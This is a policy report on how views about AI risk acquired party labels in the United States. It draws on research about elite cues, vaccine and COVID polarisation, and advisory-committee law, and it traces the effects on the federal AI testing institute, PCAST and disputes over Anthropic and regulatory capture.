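# How AI risk expertise acquired party labels, and the effects on government advisory and evaluation bodies

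## The bodies that advise on and test AI, and what a party label means

In the United States, many people now associate views about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the experts who hold those views, with one political party or the other. AI risk expertise is specialist knowledge of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to test for it. Partisan coding is the process by which people come to see a technical view, or those who hold it, as belonging to one party. The resulting party label is the party that an audience associates with a view, an expert or a body. Governments need AI risk expertise to test AI models and to advise the officials who make policy on them. This report examines how party labels affect the public bodies that supply that expertise.

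A body that tests AI depends on public and political trust more than most safety agencies do. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), compared AI testing with car testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. The federal body that tests AI models works through voluntary agreements with developers and helps to write voluntary standards. Its warnings matter only if a company, an agency or Congress chooses to act. Few outsiders can repeat its tests, since some involve unreleased models. The people who must act come from both parties, because control of the White House and Congress changes hands. In 2004 GAO, the audit office of Congress, reached a similar conclusion about panels of outside advisers, which it said must be fairly balanced, and be seen as such, to be effective. Whether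 people trust a testing body does not show whether its findings are right.

### Who tests and who advises

An evaluation institute is a government body whose own staff test AI models. The Biden administration founded the American one in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. NIST (2025) reported in slides from June 2025 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after an executive order of September 29 that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes as replacing the term "artificial intelligence". "The US institute"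 refers to the body under all three names.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American systems with those of adversaries and looks for backdoors in the adversaries' systems. For example, it recently assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Its listed tasks also include representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", a policy aim that has little to do with measurement.

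The institute gets access to American models through agreements with their makers. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the institute test models before and after release. The institute also writes guidance for other testers. NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a model gives someone attempting a harmful task.

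The institute's staff are federal employees under a political chain of command. The head of NIST, who is also an under secretary of commerce, has served as the institute's acting director since the last director resigned. The institute's budget is $10 million a year, which ABC News reports is about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

An advisory committee is a panel of outside members who advise officials but do not decide. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, put the number across the federal government at about 1,000 at the start of 2025. One of them, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, covers AI. Congress directed the Secretary of Commerce to establish it in consultation with several other officials (U.S. Code, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*). The secretary chose 27 members in 2022 and added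 four in 2024. The Commerce Department said the first group came from universities, industry, nonprofits and civil society, and was chosen after the public submitted nominations. In July 2025, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page listed no upcoming meetings.

An agency cannot lawfully abolish such a committee if Congress requires it by statute, but the agency's leaders can close one that the agency set up on its own authority, and in 2025 several did. McKenzie and Taylor (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*, reported closures at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the US Geological Survey after an executive order on shrinking the bureaucracy. The Commerce Department's *Federal advisory committees* page records that the secretary ended fourteen discretionary committees on the ground that they had fulfilled their purposes.

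White House councils are the closest of these bodies to the president, and the best known is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). President Trump created the present council on January 23, 2025, through an order published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025). The order allows up to 24 members and makes two White House officials the chairs: the science adviser and the special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency. The president appoints the members from outside government, who serve without pay. The council ends after two years unless the president extends it. PCAST has no laboratory and does no testing, but it can influence what a president hears about AI. In November 2026, the White House said that Trump had commissioned a report from it on AI risks.

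Alongside PCAST there is now a task force led by four officials, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. One of the four is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the group had 120 days to analyze AI's risks and opportunities. It had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

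### The "fairly balanced" rule and its reach

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to govern panels that bring outsiders into government. The definition of an advisory committee in title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Government Organization and Employees*, includes any committee, board, council, task force or similar group that the president or an agency establishes or uses to obtain advice. These groups should be "advisory only", and officials make the decisions.

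The best-known requirement is that a committee's membership be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and "the functions to ...", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023). A companion clause, in the General Services Administration's copy of the statute, *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, calls for provisions to ensure that advice is not "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest".

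Both clauses are weaker than they sound. They clearly bind committees that Congress establishes, but the National Academies point out that they apply to executive-branch committees only "to the extent they are applicable", and the act does not define that extent. "Points of view" also does not mean party. Under the current rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), agencies should consider which groups a committee's recommendations might affect and which areas of expertise or perspectives would help, and then conduct broad outreach. The guidance does not mention party membership, so a panel of twelve people from industry, universities and trade unions could satisfy it even if they all belonged to the same party.

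Enforcement is also weak. Courts have mostly either held that they cannot review a committee's balance or deferred heavily to the agency, because they find no usable standard in the text. The regulations disclaim any right that a private party could enforce. Under them, members also serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, so an official who dislikes a panel's composition can usually change it.

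The act does not cover the US institute's own staff. It excludes any committee made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, and it concerns groups that meet to give advice, whereas the institute is an office that carries out tests. The institute's ordinary work is therefore not subject to the act's requirements for charters, public notices, open meetings and minutes. The institute could also hire all its scientists from a single circle of researchers without breaching the balance clause. The act would apply if the institute convened outside experts as a standing panel and asked them for joint recommendations, but not if it consulted the same experts one at a time, because the regulations exempt meetings that seek individual advice.

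### Four things that resemble partisan coding

Experts disagree about AI risk for reasons that have nothing to do with party. One specialist may think a testing body should study only dangers it can already demonstrate, while another may think it should also study harms for which no good test yet exists. Either could vote for either party. Their views become partisan-coded when listeners infer a party from them, and the harm comes when listeners accept or reject a view because of that inference.

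The effects of party labels are harder to separate from ordinary policy change after an election. Presidents have assembled their own science advisers since 1933, and FABBS's *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* (2026), from a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, observes that the committee tends to represent the administration's interests. As is routine, Trump's 2025 order revoked the one under which President Biden's council had worked. Voters elect presidents partly to change priorities, and an administration can want less work on one risk and more on another without thinking that the displaced experts belong to the other party.

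The choice of members for the new council looks more like a preference for technology executives than a test of party loyalty, though an observer could easily confuse the two. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, found that almost all of the first 13 appointees were current or former chief executives of large technology companies, and that only one was a university scientist. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served were university scientists, and the mix was similar under Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden. Trump chose both councils, so the president's party cannot explain the difference between them. Two of the new members had also served before, Lisa Su of the chip company AMD under Biden and Michael Dell under Bush. Still, a list of names cannot rule out a test of party loyalty.

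The same list does raise concerns about conflicts of interest, where a private stake could sway someone's official judgment. The council now preparing advice on AI risk includes the heads of Nvidia, AMD and Meta, companies with a lot of money at stake in AI. Those stakes would exist under any president. Federal ethics rules deal with them by sorting committee members into types. "Special government employees", who serve at most 130 days a year, must give their own best judgment and file financial disclosures. "Representatives" speak for an outside group. Officials expect them to be biased in its favor, and agencies do not review them for conflicts. GAO found in 2004 that some agencies had appointed experts as representatives of their fields, and so had not reviewed them for conflicts.

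The same fact can raise a concern about conflict of interest and be used for partisan coding. Effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good by evidence and reasoning, is a major funder of work on AI risk. A grant from the movement raises a conflict-of-interest question because it could sway a researcher's judgment. People can also treat the grant as evidence that the researcher is a Democrat, which is partisan coding.

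Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is distorted to serve the firms it is meant to govern. The term fits the US institute only loosely, since the institute does not regulate, but its findings could still be skewed in the firms' favor. In November 2026, ABC News cited critics who feared that the White House might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Staff had recently been asked to report to the White House informally. The institute's formal role as industry's "primary point of contact" in government gives some support to that worry, although the role does not itself amount to capture. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support, which could be a sign of capture or a sign that the firms value the tests. Comparing the institute's findings with the firms' interests would settle the question, whichever party is in power.

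The word "political" covers several of these complaints, and people on opposing sides use it. Trump's order creating PCAST blamed "ideological dogmas" that "inject politics into the heart of the scientific method". Less than two years later, critics accused the Trump White House of politicizing AI testing. Neither charge is very informative until the person making it says which of these things has happened.

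### From label to credibility and back

A party label can affect a technical body through a chain of steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

Party labeling usually begins with an elite cue, a signal from a politician or other prominent partisan about where their side stands. Issue ownership, the public's belief that one party handles a subject better, can strengthen the effect. If voters trust one party more on AI safety, each alarming test result helps that party a little and gives the other a reason to play it down.

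Political vetting means screening candidates for a technical post by their affiliations, donations, past employers or stated views. Once a kind of expertise carries a party label, extensive experience in it can count against a candidate whose technical qualifications nobody disputes. Specialists who expect a hostile reception may also not apply, which narrows the field of candidates without any official rejecting anyone and without leaving a record.

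Control over appointments leads to control over what a body studies, whom it reports to and what it may publish. Leaders chosen through vetting have reason to avoid findings that would embarrass the people who chose them. Closer control can also bring benefits. Some people cited by ABC News argued that moving the US institute's officials closer to the president could make the institute more prominent and perhaps bring it more funding.

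Researchers usually measure partisan differences in public trust by the party gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer. If 70% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans said they trusted a test result, the gap would be 20 points. A wide gap does not show which group is mistaken. If officials have suppressed unwelcome findings, it is reasonable to distrust the findings they release, and the gap reflects the officials' control over the findings as much as the party label.

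Losing credibility then strengthens a body's party label. People who already distrust the body take each one-sided appointment or withheld report as confirmation that it belongs to the other party, and when power changes hands, the incoming officials have a stronger case for replacing its staff. The label can also come after the appointment that it seems to explain. For example, a president might dismiss a director over a purely personal quarrel, and outsiders might read the dismissal as partisan.

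## How a technical question acquires a party label

Most technical questions never acquire a party label. Democrats and Republicans argue about how much to spend on bridges, but not about how engineers should calculate the load on one. A technical question usually becomes partisan only after politicians take visibly different sides on it and the public then learns which party is on which side. Studies of legislatures show how politicians divide, and polls and experiments show how the division spreads to the public.

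### Four triggers in early AI legislation

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, looked at how American state legislatures handled AI between 2019 and 2022, when neither party had an established position on it. They identify four features of a policy debate that can set off party conflict, and call them partisan triggers:

- How legislators define the problem. They might object to a hiring algorithm because nobody can see how it works, or because it treats Black applicants unfairly. A complaint about racial bias is more likely to revive an existing party dispute.
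- Which policy tool they propose. A rule that companies must notify people asks little of anyone. A mandatory test or a new agency raises the old argument about the size of government.
- Which stakeholders take part. Legislators notice who testifies, and a bill with only civil rights groups on one side and only businesses on the other looks familiar to both parties.
- Which policy area they attach the issue to. Established areas such as criminal justice or education have their own regular participants and usual remedies, and often their own party quarrel, which a new issue can inherit.

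A questionnaire emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 drew replies from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Overall, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. The parties gave similar answers to general questions. For example, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

Democrats and Republicans differed more over what government should do. Formal regulation was favored by 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, and Republicans were about 31 percentage points less supportive of increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI. An evaluation institute adds to that capacity, so legislators could agree that AI was risky and still disagree about a public body to measure the risk.

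The party gap also depended heavily on how AI was used. About three in ten legislators in each party thought the risks of self-driving cars outweighed the benefits. For police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought so, and for autonomous weapons the figures were 65% and 29%. When asked whom policymakers should listen to, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, and Democrats gave more weight to academics on AI policy in general. But both parties ranked academics second out of seven groups on AI's ethical and social effects.

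Jacobson and colleagues studied how legislators behaved on real bills, using the testimony, debates and votes behind four state laws. Idaho's 2019 law covered pretrial risk assessment software, which estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. One representative denied that such bias existed, and a witness for the state's defense lawyers called it a theoretical problem, unlike the unfairness of the bail system the software might replace. The Republican sponsor then dropped the bias requirement and kept a rule opening the software's documentation to the public, with no exception for trade secrets. The legislature passed the bill unanimously.

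In Illinois, rules on AI in hiring lost some Republican support as they became more demanding. A 2019 law, passed with votes from both parties, required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. A 2021 amendment required employers who relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. A small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

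Colorado passed two laws a year apart with very different votes. The 2021 law, which passed on a party-line vote, required insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for radical changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The 2022 law paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools while a working group developed a policy. Six academics spoke or wrote in favor, only two witnesses opposed it, and some of the most vocal critics of the insurance bill supported it. The facial recognition law was the stricter of the two, so leniency cannot explain why it won more Republican votes.

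Jacobson and colleagues attribute the early cooperation to AI's novelty. AI had no policy area of its own, no settled coalitions and no established party cues, so a bill's backers had some choice about where to place it. The researchers call this "subsystem shopping", meaning that advocates pursue a goal in whichever policy area is most politically favorable. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. That testimony helped supporters present the bill as being about government technology, which interested legislators who had shown little enthusiasm for a criminal justice bill.

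Business interests sometimes pushed for regulation too. The trade association for bail insurers, who lose business when courts release more defendants without bail, played a central part in drafting the Idaho bill. Republican legislators therefore heard an established industry asking for rules, while AI developers were poorly organized in the states at that time.

Some of the agreement was shallow. Rules about notice and consent appealed to Democrats who saw them as a first step and to Republicans who saw them as a light burden or as tacit approval of the technology. Jacobson and colleagues call this a "pseudo-consensus" and doubt that it can survive proposals for stronger rules. They also expect cooperation to become harder as developers lobby more effectively and legislators connect AI to subjects already associated with one party.

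The study has several weaknesses as a general account. It covered only bills that became law, so it missed any that party conflict had killed and probably overstates early cooperation. The triggers also tended to change together. The Illinois amendment, for example, introduced both a heavier requirement and the subject of race, and four laws are too few to separate their effects. Only about 43 survey respondents were Democrats, so a party gap of 15 points could easily have gone undetected. Legislators who answer an unsolicited email about AI may also be unusually interested in it. None of the four laws dealt with the national security risks that the US institute studies.

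### Elite cues and climate change

The theory of elite cues explains how a division among politicians can spread to voters, few of whom will ever read the testimony on an insurance bill. Most people have neither the time nor the training to judge a climate model, so they look for a shortcut, and the position of a party they already support is easy to find. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) points out that such shortcuts are often unreliable and that voters may follow them mechanically.

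A Republican voter may adopt a view because Republican politicians hold it, or reject one because Democratic politicians hold it. Political scientists call the first kind of influence an in-group cue and the second an out-group cue. If opinions come from such cues, people who follow political news closely should differ most by party, because they receive the most cues.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that how much news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their skepticism about climate change. It had no such connection with their doubts about evolution, another subject on which many conservatives reject a scientific consensus. Those doubts must therefore have some other source, and religious upbringing is an obvious candidate.

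The history of climate opinion also fits the theory. Tesler reports that in the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming, so conservative values alone did not produce the later skepticism. Of the nations Tesler compared, the United States was the only one where interest in politics predicted both more skepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals.

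Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Democratic politicians contributed more than Republican politicians to Republican voters' skepticism about climate change. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into measures of climate skepticism, by year from 1986 to 2014 and by quarter from 2001 to 2014. They used automated analysis of news coverage to track possible causes over the same period, including cues from each party. Skepticism moved with party cues, especially those from Democrats, including among Republican supporters. Merkley and Stecula interpret this as a backlash in which Republicans became more doubtful of climate change as they heard more about it from Democrats.

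Two trends can move together without one causing the other, so the researchers also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They report that it provides further evidence of a causal effect. Such an experiment can show that a cue can change a survey answer, but not how much of thirty years' change in opinion the cues produced. Mechanical Turk workers are also not a representative sample of voters.

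If the backlash account is right, prominent and frequent support from one party would be enough to give a technical view a party label, even if the opposing party never attacked it. This is awkward for experts, who usually welcome a politician's support.

Others blame climate skepticism on a long campaign by industry and conservative groups to mislead the public. Breakthrough Journal's *Debate* sets out the disagreement. Merkley and Stecula answer that there is relatively little evidence that the campaign directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way. Even if they are right, the campaign could have worked indirectly, by persuading politicians who then gave cues to voters.

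### Two vaccines that took different routes

Researchers who study only the issues that became partisan cannot tell which features made them partisan, because issues that stayed calm may share those features. A better method is to compare a contested issue with a similar one that stayed calm. *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013) compares the vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) in this way. Both viruses spread through sex and can cause cancer. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended both vaccines for all young people in the relevant group.

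States added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements without political controversy in the years after the CDC endorsed it in the 1990s. The HPV vaccine caused an uproar after its approval in 2006. Dozens of states considered bills to require it, and all but one defeated them. By 2013 only 33% of adolescent girls had completed the course of HPV shots, while hepatitis B coverage had stayed at about 90% even during the fight over HPV.

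*A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum 2017) traces the difference to decisions by Merck, which makes the HPV vaccine Gardasil. Merck applied for fast-track approval, which regulators reserve for treatments of serious diseases. Cervical cancer met that standard, so the first approval covered only girls and women, and the news media had a story about vaccinating young girls against a sexually transmitted infection. Merck then paid for a national campaign to have state legislatures require the vaccine. It worked through Women in Government, a group that religious conservatives knew for supporting sex education and opposing abortion restrictions. Merck also contributed to the campaigns of Texas's Republican governor, Rick Perry, who ordered that the vaccine be required for school. The Texas legislature overturned the order after the press reported the contributions.

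Legislatures usually delegate the list of required vaccines to public health boards, which update it with little publicity. Interest groups have few ways to influence the boards and so little reason to draw attention to them. Kahan and Landrum argue that if the HPV vaccine had gone through this process, most parents would have first heard about it from their child's pediatrician instead of from news about a political fight. Religious conservative groups had publicly promised not to oppose the vaccine if legislatures did not make it mandatory. In 2015, Rhode Island became only the second state to require the HPV vaccine, which it did through the administrative process.

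Kahan and Landrum explain the public's reaction through "cultural cognition", the tendency of people in close-knit groups to interpret evidence about a disputed risk in line with their peers' prevailing view. The groups in this research differ in cultural values, which overlap with party but are not the same. People who valued traditional gender roles and individual autonomy tended to think the vaccine's risks outweighed its benefits, while people with more egalitarian and collective values tended to think the opposite. Balanced, accurate information pushed the groups further apart.

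An experiment by Kahan and other colleagues tested what happens when experts appear to take sides. Participants read arguments about the vaccine from fictional public health experts, whose apparent cultural values the researchers varied. When an expert with the participant's own values argued for the position the participant already favored, and an expert with opposite values argued against it, the groups disagreed more. When the experts swapped sides, the difference between the groups disappeared. Participants in every group gave expert opinion a lot of weight, but the expert's apparent values affected which opinion they accepted.

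The comparison between the vaccines is persuasive but imperfect. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to child, so parents have less reason to associate that vaccine with sex. The CDC endorsed it for both boys and girls, and in an earlier decade. Any of these differences could partly explain why the hepatitis B vaccine caused less controversy.

Vaccines can become politically disputed even after a period without controversy. KFF Health News' *Effort To Halt Use Of mRNA Vaccines* reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has criticized the hepatitis B vaccine. The HPV vaccine is again under official review, although an opinion article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, argues that no new data on its safety or effectiveness prompted the review.

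### How quickly the parties diverged on COVID-19

The parties took years to divide over climate change, but their messages on COVID-19 diverged within weeks. Jon Green and colleagues analyzed all 30,887 tweets about the disease that members of Congress sent between January 17 and March 31, 2020, according to Ohio State University's *Twitter posts reveal polarization in Congress on COVID-19* (2020). Their algorithm identified the sender's party 76% of the time from a tweet's text and date alone. Green said that polarization became evident "pretty quickly" once the parties began to work out the issue's political implications.

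According to the summary of the findings in *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information*, Democrats more often mentioned threats to public health and American workers, and Republicans more often mentioned China and businesses. An algorithm can detect a difference in emphasis even if both parties accept the same facts, so the 76% figure does not by itself show a dispute about the science. The same article does describe one such dispute, reporting that President Trump and other prominent Republicans consistently played down the seriousness of the disease.

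The parties continued to emphasize different parts of the public health response through 2020. *Partisan Differences in Twitter Language Among US Legislators During the COVID-19 Pandemic* covers more than 300,000 tweets from January to October of that year. Democrats wrote more about racial disparities in care, testing and public health guidelines, while Republicans wrote more about vaccine development and hospital equipment. *Partisan Differences in Legislators’ Discussion of Vaccination on Twitter*, a separate analysis of 14,519 tweets about vaccination by state and federal legislators, found that Republicans were more likely to praise the speed of vaccine development and the success of Operation Warp Speed, the Trump administration's vaccine program.

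Canadian politicians gave the public different cues about COVID-19 than American politicians did. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* examined 1,260 tweets about the disease by members of the Canadian parliament from January 1 to March 28, 2020. The three main parties urged social distancing and handwashing in roughly equal proportions, and no member of any party suggested that concern about the disease was exaggerated. Later studies found that party affected attitudes to COVID-19 in the United States but apparently not in Canada. This is what the theory of elite cues predicts, although the two countries also differ in their media, their health systems and how strongly their citizens identify with a party.

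### Do politicians lead, follow or react to the remedy?

The evidence that politicians lead opinion is strongest for climate change. Attentive conservatives trusted climate scientists before the parties divided, and became the most skeptical afterward. A national survey experiment by Tesler suggests that Americans would be less skeptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it. A similar consensus in Congress about evolution would not reduce doubts about it, so politicians seem to have the most influence on subjects where people have no firm view.

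Politicians also have good reason to follow their voters. The divide over the HPV vaccine drew on values about sex, gender and family that people held long before Merck's campaign, and a legislator who opposed a mandate may have been representing constituents. The Idaho sponsor rewrote a bill to suit what colleagues already believed about race. On climate, politicians may speak up more when their supporters are already receptive, which would also make their cues and public opinion move together. These examples don't show that voters usually move first, but they mean that a correlation between cues and opinion probably overstates how much politicians lead voters.

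People may also react to the policy that a finding seems to require. Campbell said in Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) that the cure "can be more immediately threatening than the problem." Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this idea in four studies in *Solution Aversion*. In one, 55% of Republicans agreed with the climate science when the researchers paired it with a free-market solution, but only 22% did when the researchers paired the same evidence with government regulation. The effect extends beyond conservatives. In a study about crime, people who supported gun control were more skeptical of a problem when they disliked the solution it implied.

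This explanation fits the state legislators well, who agreed about AI's risks but divided over formal regulation. It also means that experts can acquire a party label from a remedy they never proposed, if their audience assumes that a warning leads to regulation. But it does not by itself explain the timing of the climate divide. Conservatives presumably also disliked regulation in the 1990s, when attentive conservatives still believed the scientists.

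The most plausible explanation for the public divide over climate change is that politicians were the main cause, and that dislike of regulation was one reason the parties took the sides they did. For HPV vaccination, people's existing values and the publicity around the mandates seem to have mattered more than cues from any particular politician.

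## How warnings about AI became tied to party in the United States

Republicans and Democrats were still working together on AI in February 2024, when the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a joint task force. By September 2026 President Trump was calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax and accusing Democrats of stoking panic. In the years between, politicians and their advisers tied warnings about AI to party through cues that were often more about a particular policy, donor or company than about the risk itself.

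### The Biden order and the House task force

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Defense One (2024) reported that the order had also led to safeguards on the government's use of AI in areas such as benefits, and to a rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programs. The order therefore combined security testing with civil rights. Its mandate on companies and its concern with discrimination were two of the features that set off party conflict in state legislatures.

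Trump soon promised on the campaign trail to cancel the order, and in July 2024 Republicans put the promise in their platform. They wrote that the order held back innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). They did not claim in the platform that AI was safe, but a voter who heard the promise would conclude that reporting safety tests to the government was part of a left-wing policy.

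Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at a free-market think tank, blamed Biden for the division. In the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, he said Biden's 110-page executive order "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing bipartisan momentum for legislation. He thought Biden should have worked with Congress first.

The House task force is partial evidence against that view. Johnson and Jeffries launched it about four months after Biden signed the order. It had 24 members from 20 committees, divided equally between the parties, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) records that the task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, and Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, released a 273-page report on December 17, 2024, after Trump had won the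 election. Jeffries called for guardrails against bad actors and thanked Johnson for the partnership (Hakeem Jeffries's office, 2024). The parties kept cooperating after both the order and the platform. Thierer's point about legislation holds up better, because the task force produced recommendations, not a law.

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely tied to effective altruism, was paying the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. According to Fortune's (2023) account of the article, critics feared that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules for technology firms. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation retold the same findings as a story about a "left-wing billionaire-backed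 philanthropic organization", which linked the fellows to the political left for its readers.

### The White House turns against "AI safety"

Trump revoked Biden's AI order when he returned to office in January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. Value the Markets' *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* reports that he also criticized the Biden administration as too averse to risk and mocked a speech Kamala Harris had given as vice president at an earlier summit. Listeners could easily conclude that AI safety was a concern of the administration that voters had just replaced. Vance was more moderate later that year, when he said that AI would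 probably both help and hurt people.

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, publicly criticized the AI developer Anthropic. He was replying on X to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, that described advanced AI as "a real and mysterious creature" and urged AI companies to be open about what they were building. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" that relied on fear, and said it was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups.

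Regulatory capture is a charge about commercial interests that people in either party could make, but within a week the argument was about party. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Sacks replied that the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump was praising Anthropic, and that this was all anyone needed to know. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, agreed. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, Sacks also said the real issue was Anthropic's plan to bring in "Woke AI" through Democratic states such as California.

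In his answer to Hoffman, Sacks invited readers to judge a company's safety policy by the politics of someone who had praised it, which is an unusually clear case of partisan coding. His answer also resembles the backlash against Democratic cues on climate change that Merkley and Stecula describe.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to shed the label. In a statement on October 21, he aligned himself with Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He also pointed out that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and held a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon.

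### The dispute over regulatory capture

Much of the critics' case does not depend on which party Anthropic's leaders supported. The critics argue that a few wealthy donors paid both for work on AI risk and for the advisers who brought it to Congress. Biden's AI staff then took jobs at Anthropic, which wanted stronger rules and whose chief executive had publicly supported Harris, as Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted. A rich company could afford to comply with those rules, but a new competitor might not, so fear of AI would benefit Anthropic even if its leaders sincerely felt it.

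The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, which the Meta co-founder Dustin Moskovitz runs with his wife. Another of the couple's organizations gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. One Horizon fellow had worked at OpenAI just before joining the office of Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator on a committee that had recently announced plans to license AI.

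Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the foundation was separate from Horizon. According to The New American, a right-wing magazine, Levine also denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

The fellows worked for members of both parties. Fortune reported that Open Philanthropy funded a fellow for each of Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main partners on AI legislation. Two of the three, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, were Republicans. The record supports a concern about concentrated influence but gives little support to the idea that the network existed to serve Democrats. The funding also does not show what advice the fellows gave or whether the senators took it.

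On March 1, 2026, Sacks accused Biden's staff of going to Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. He was responding to a December 2024 video in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said Biden officials had warned that AI would belong to two or three big companies, which the government would control and protect from competition. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative advocacy group, reported that Sacks's post had drawn nearly 60 million views.

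Amodei had already acknowledged that Anthropic, like every major AI company, hired policy experts from recent administrations. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he wrote that the company had hired both Republicans and Democrats and that its advisory council included senior former Trump officials. The dispute is therefore about what the hiring means. Taking a job afterward does not show that officials favored a future employer, though it is reasonable to ask whether they did. Andreessen's account is one investor's memory of private meetings. The reporting rule Biden adopted was much milder than the plan Andreessen described, since it required developers to share test results and did not reserve AI for a few firms.

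The argument about incumbents is the most serious of the three. Much of the cost of a license or a mandatory test is the same for a company of any size, so it takes a larger share of a small company's budget. In 2023, the AI researcher Deborah Raji said that only some companies would be able to comply with licensing and that it would entrench existing monopolies. Sacks has extended the argument to open-source models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that he was still accusing Amodei of seeking rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

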